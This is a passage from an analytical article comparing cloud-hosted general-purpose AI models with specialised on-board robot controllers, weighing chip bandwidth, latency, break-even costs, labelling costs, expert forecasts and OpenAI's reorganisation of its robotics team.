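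A 200-billion-parameter model therefore fits in Thor's memory today but would be far too slow. A 30-billion-parameter model that reasoned for 500 tokens would take about as long as Astra does over the internet. Bandwidth grew by about 10% a year between the two generations, and at that rate it would be about 35 years before the 30-billion-parameter model could answer in one second. Cutting the 500 tokens to 50 would bring the time below three seconds on today's chip. Some large models use only part of their weights for each token, which also raises the speed limit set by bandwidth.

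VLAs avoid much of this problem because they generate movements in a few passes. They also need much less memory. Jayaraj (2026) notes in *Robotics will not have a clean Llama moment* that Physical Intelligence's open models need a little over 8 GB to run, although fully retraining one takes 70 GB. Agility Robotics controls the whole body of its humanoid Digit with a network of fewer than a million parameters, which would fit on almost any computer.

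In cars, NVIDIA's DRIVE AGX Thor performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, roughly four times as many as its predecessor, DRIVE Orin. NVIDIA does not publish what carmakers pay for it. The 2-billion-parameter Alpamayo 2 Edge plans a path in 160 to 190 milliseconds on Thor. Alpamayo 2 Super has 32 billion parameters, 16 times as many. If computing time grows in proportion to size, it would need two more fourfold increases in chip speed to plan as quickly. If chip generations are three years apart, a car could run it that quickly in about 2031, though slow growth in memory bandwidth could delay that.

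Better small models may arrive sooner than better chips. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. That comparison used tests of knowledge and reasoning, not robot control, but if robot skill followed the same pattern, an open model as good as September's Astra would run on a gaming computer by about September 2027. A high-end card such as the RTX 4090 can draw 450 watts, more than the 400 watts assumed earlier for a robot's motors, so such a model would suit a computer beside a fixed arm better than one inside a walking robot.

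### How the break-even point moves

In the earlier household example, a $580 controller became cheaper than Astra after about 105 repetitions. If the price of a $5 Astra attempt falls 13-fold in a year, the break-even point rises to about 1,400 repetitions, or almost four years of daily use. After a second such year it reaches about 45,000, because the two controllers' running costs are then only about a cent apart per attempt. If prices only halve each year, the break-even point after one year is about 220 repetitions, or seven months of daily use.

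Cheaper cloud models therefore strengthen their position most in homes, where furniture and objects change before a specialised controller can pay for itself.

The result is different in a factory. The table uses the earlier parts-in-a-tray example and adds $2.50 an hour for the robot, assuming a $50,000 robot that works for 20,000 hours. The general-purpose model succeeds 95% of the time and the specialised controller 99%.

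| Change | Break-even number of parts | Days of work for one specialised robot |
|---|---|---|
| None (today) | 22,600 | 6 |
| Tokens 13 times cheaper | 130,000 | 37 |
| Tokens free | 216,000 | 61 |
| Tokens free, and each attempt takes 20 seconds instead of 2.5 minutes | 1.2 million | 337 |
| Tokens 13 times cheaper, and the specialised controller costs $5,000 to build instead of $25,000 | 26,000 | 7 |

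If tokens were free, the model's slowness would be the main remaining cost, because it ties up the robot for longer. If the model were also as fast as the specialised controller, almost all of the remaining difference would come from its five failures per hundred, compared with the controller's one. A line that runs for several years would still justify the specialised controller unless the model also matched its 99% success rate.

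The last row shows how easily cheaper engineering can cancel the effect of lower token prices. Cheaper models alone would not reduce engineering costs much, though. If models became 13 times cheaper, the charger program described earlier would cost about $265 instead of a little over $300, because most of the cost is the supervising engineer's time. The saving would be much greater if the engineer no longer had to supervise.

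Training data is getting cheaper too. 徐 reports NVIDIA's estimate that labelling an hour of robot video costs about $88.50 with Astra at its highest reasoning setting and $0.72 with Flora, a specialised tool that NVIDIA built on open models. The two figures are not fully comparable, and Flora is licensed only for research. Jayaraj cites an estimate that roughly 300,000 hours of robot manipulation data exist worldwide. Labelling all of it would cost about $27 million at Astra's rate and $216,000 at Flora's.

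The Substack author ameliakmichael argues that general-purpose models could improve specialised ones by building more realistic simulations, extracting movements from ordinary video or inventing better training methods. Progress could then be faster than any forecast that assumes companies must keep recording demonstrations. But ameliakmichael also warns that physical data may remain the bottleneck, and that robot-trained models might become good enough before general-purpose models can help in these ways.

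Cheaper models and faster chips will barely reduce some costs. Jayaraj, who manages hardware at an agricultural robotics company, describes robots that pass their acceptance tests and then start to miss their targets as cameras shift, tools wear and dirt builds up. The model may be producing the same output as before, so a technician has to find out what changed. A general-purpose model might use camera images to adapt to some of these changes, but the images would not show a loose bearing.

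### Forecasts

Isola expects general-purpose models to spread through robotics quickly because existing robots would not need new chips or sensors. Once a manufacturer gives the model access to a robot's sensors and motors, every later improvement happens in the data centre. He thinks engineers will probably solve the latency and reliability problems, but warns that the connection between model and robot could let hackers in.

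Researchers disagree about whether one model could do everything. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Williams it was "totally possible" for a single large model to be good at both reasoning and movement. Zeyu Shen at Princeton expects robots to keep a small local model, because Astra reacts too slowly to sudden changes and the connection can fail. The connection could still fail if Astra became a thousand times faster, and limited on-board memory bandwidth makes it unlikely that the large model itself will move onto the robot soon. The two views are compatible if the large model handles both reasoning and movement and the small one only keeps the robot safe during an outage.

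Forecasts vary widely. 徐 reports that in October Wang Xingxing, founder of the robot maker Unitree, shortened his forecast for general-purpose robots from 2–3 years to 1–2 years. He said GPT-7 might solve the problem completely in 2027. Unitree sells robot bodies, so it would gain if someone else supplied a cheap controller for them. Jia Peng, co-founder of the start-up 至简动力, expects such models to take three to five years to do productive work. Another founder, Chen Boyuan, found that GPT-6 could need 40 minutes to an hour to pick up a cup, and concluded that robots need their own foundation models. In an informal survey of more than 100 researchers at the IROS conference, about a third said that robotics research was finished, while the largest group saw large models as a tool.

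### OpenAI merges its robotics team

OpenAI has acted on the more ambitious view. *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, Fortune, November 13, 2026) reported that the company had moved its robotics researchers into its main research group and its robot hardware staff into its product division. OpenAI said the change would speed up its work on robots. At the start of 2026, its researchers had expected to build robot controllers on video-generation models such as Sora. They changed their minds after general-purpose models, including Astra, proved able to control robots directly.

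Guanya Shi of Carnegie Mellon University told Shao that OpenAI seems to regard robotics as "no longer a special problem", much as one general model now serves both programmers and lawyers. Money may also have influenced the decision. OpenAI reportedly had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the latest quarter, is preparing for a possible stock market listing, and had already dropped Sora to concentrate on its main products. The reorganisation is therefore weaker evidence about the technology than OpenAI's explanation suggests. The company still plans to show its own humanoid robot in 2027.

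Other companies are still spending heavily on specialised systems. 宋 (2026), in *OpenAI撤销机器人团队*, lists up to $1.4 billion in funding for the robot maker NEURA, Google DeepMind's release of Gemini Robotics 2, and Figure's plan to train its models on as many as 100,000 chips. One reason to keep investing is data that OpenAI does not have. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains*, reports Russ Tedrake of MIT's point that companies with robots on factory floors collect site-specific data that general datasets cannot reproduce. Cheaper tokens would not give a general-purpose model that data, although a factory could supply some of it in the prompt.
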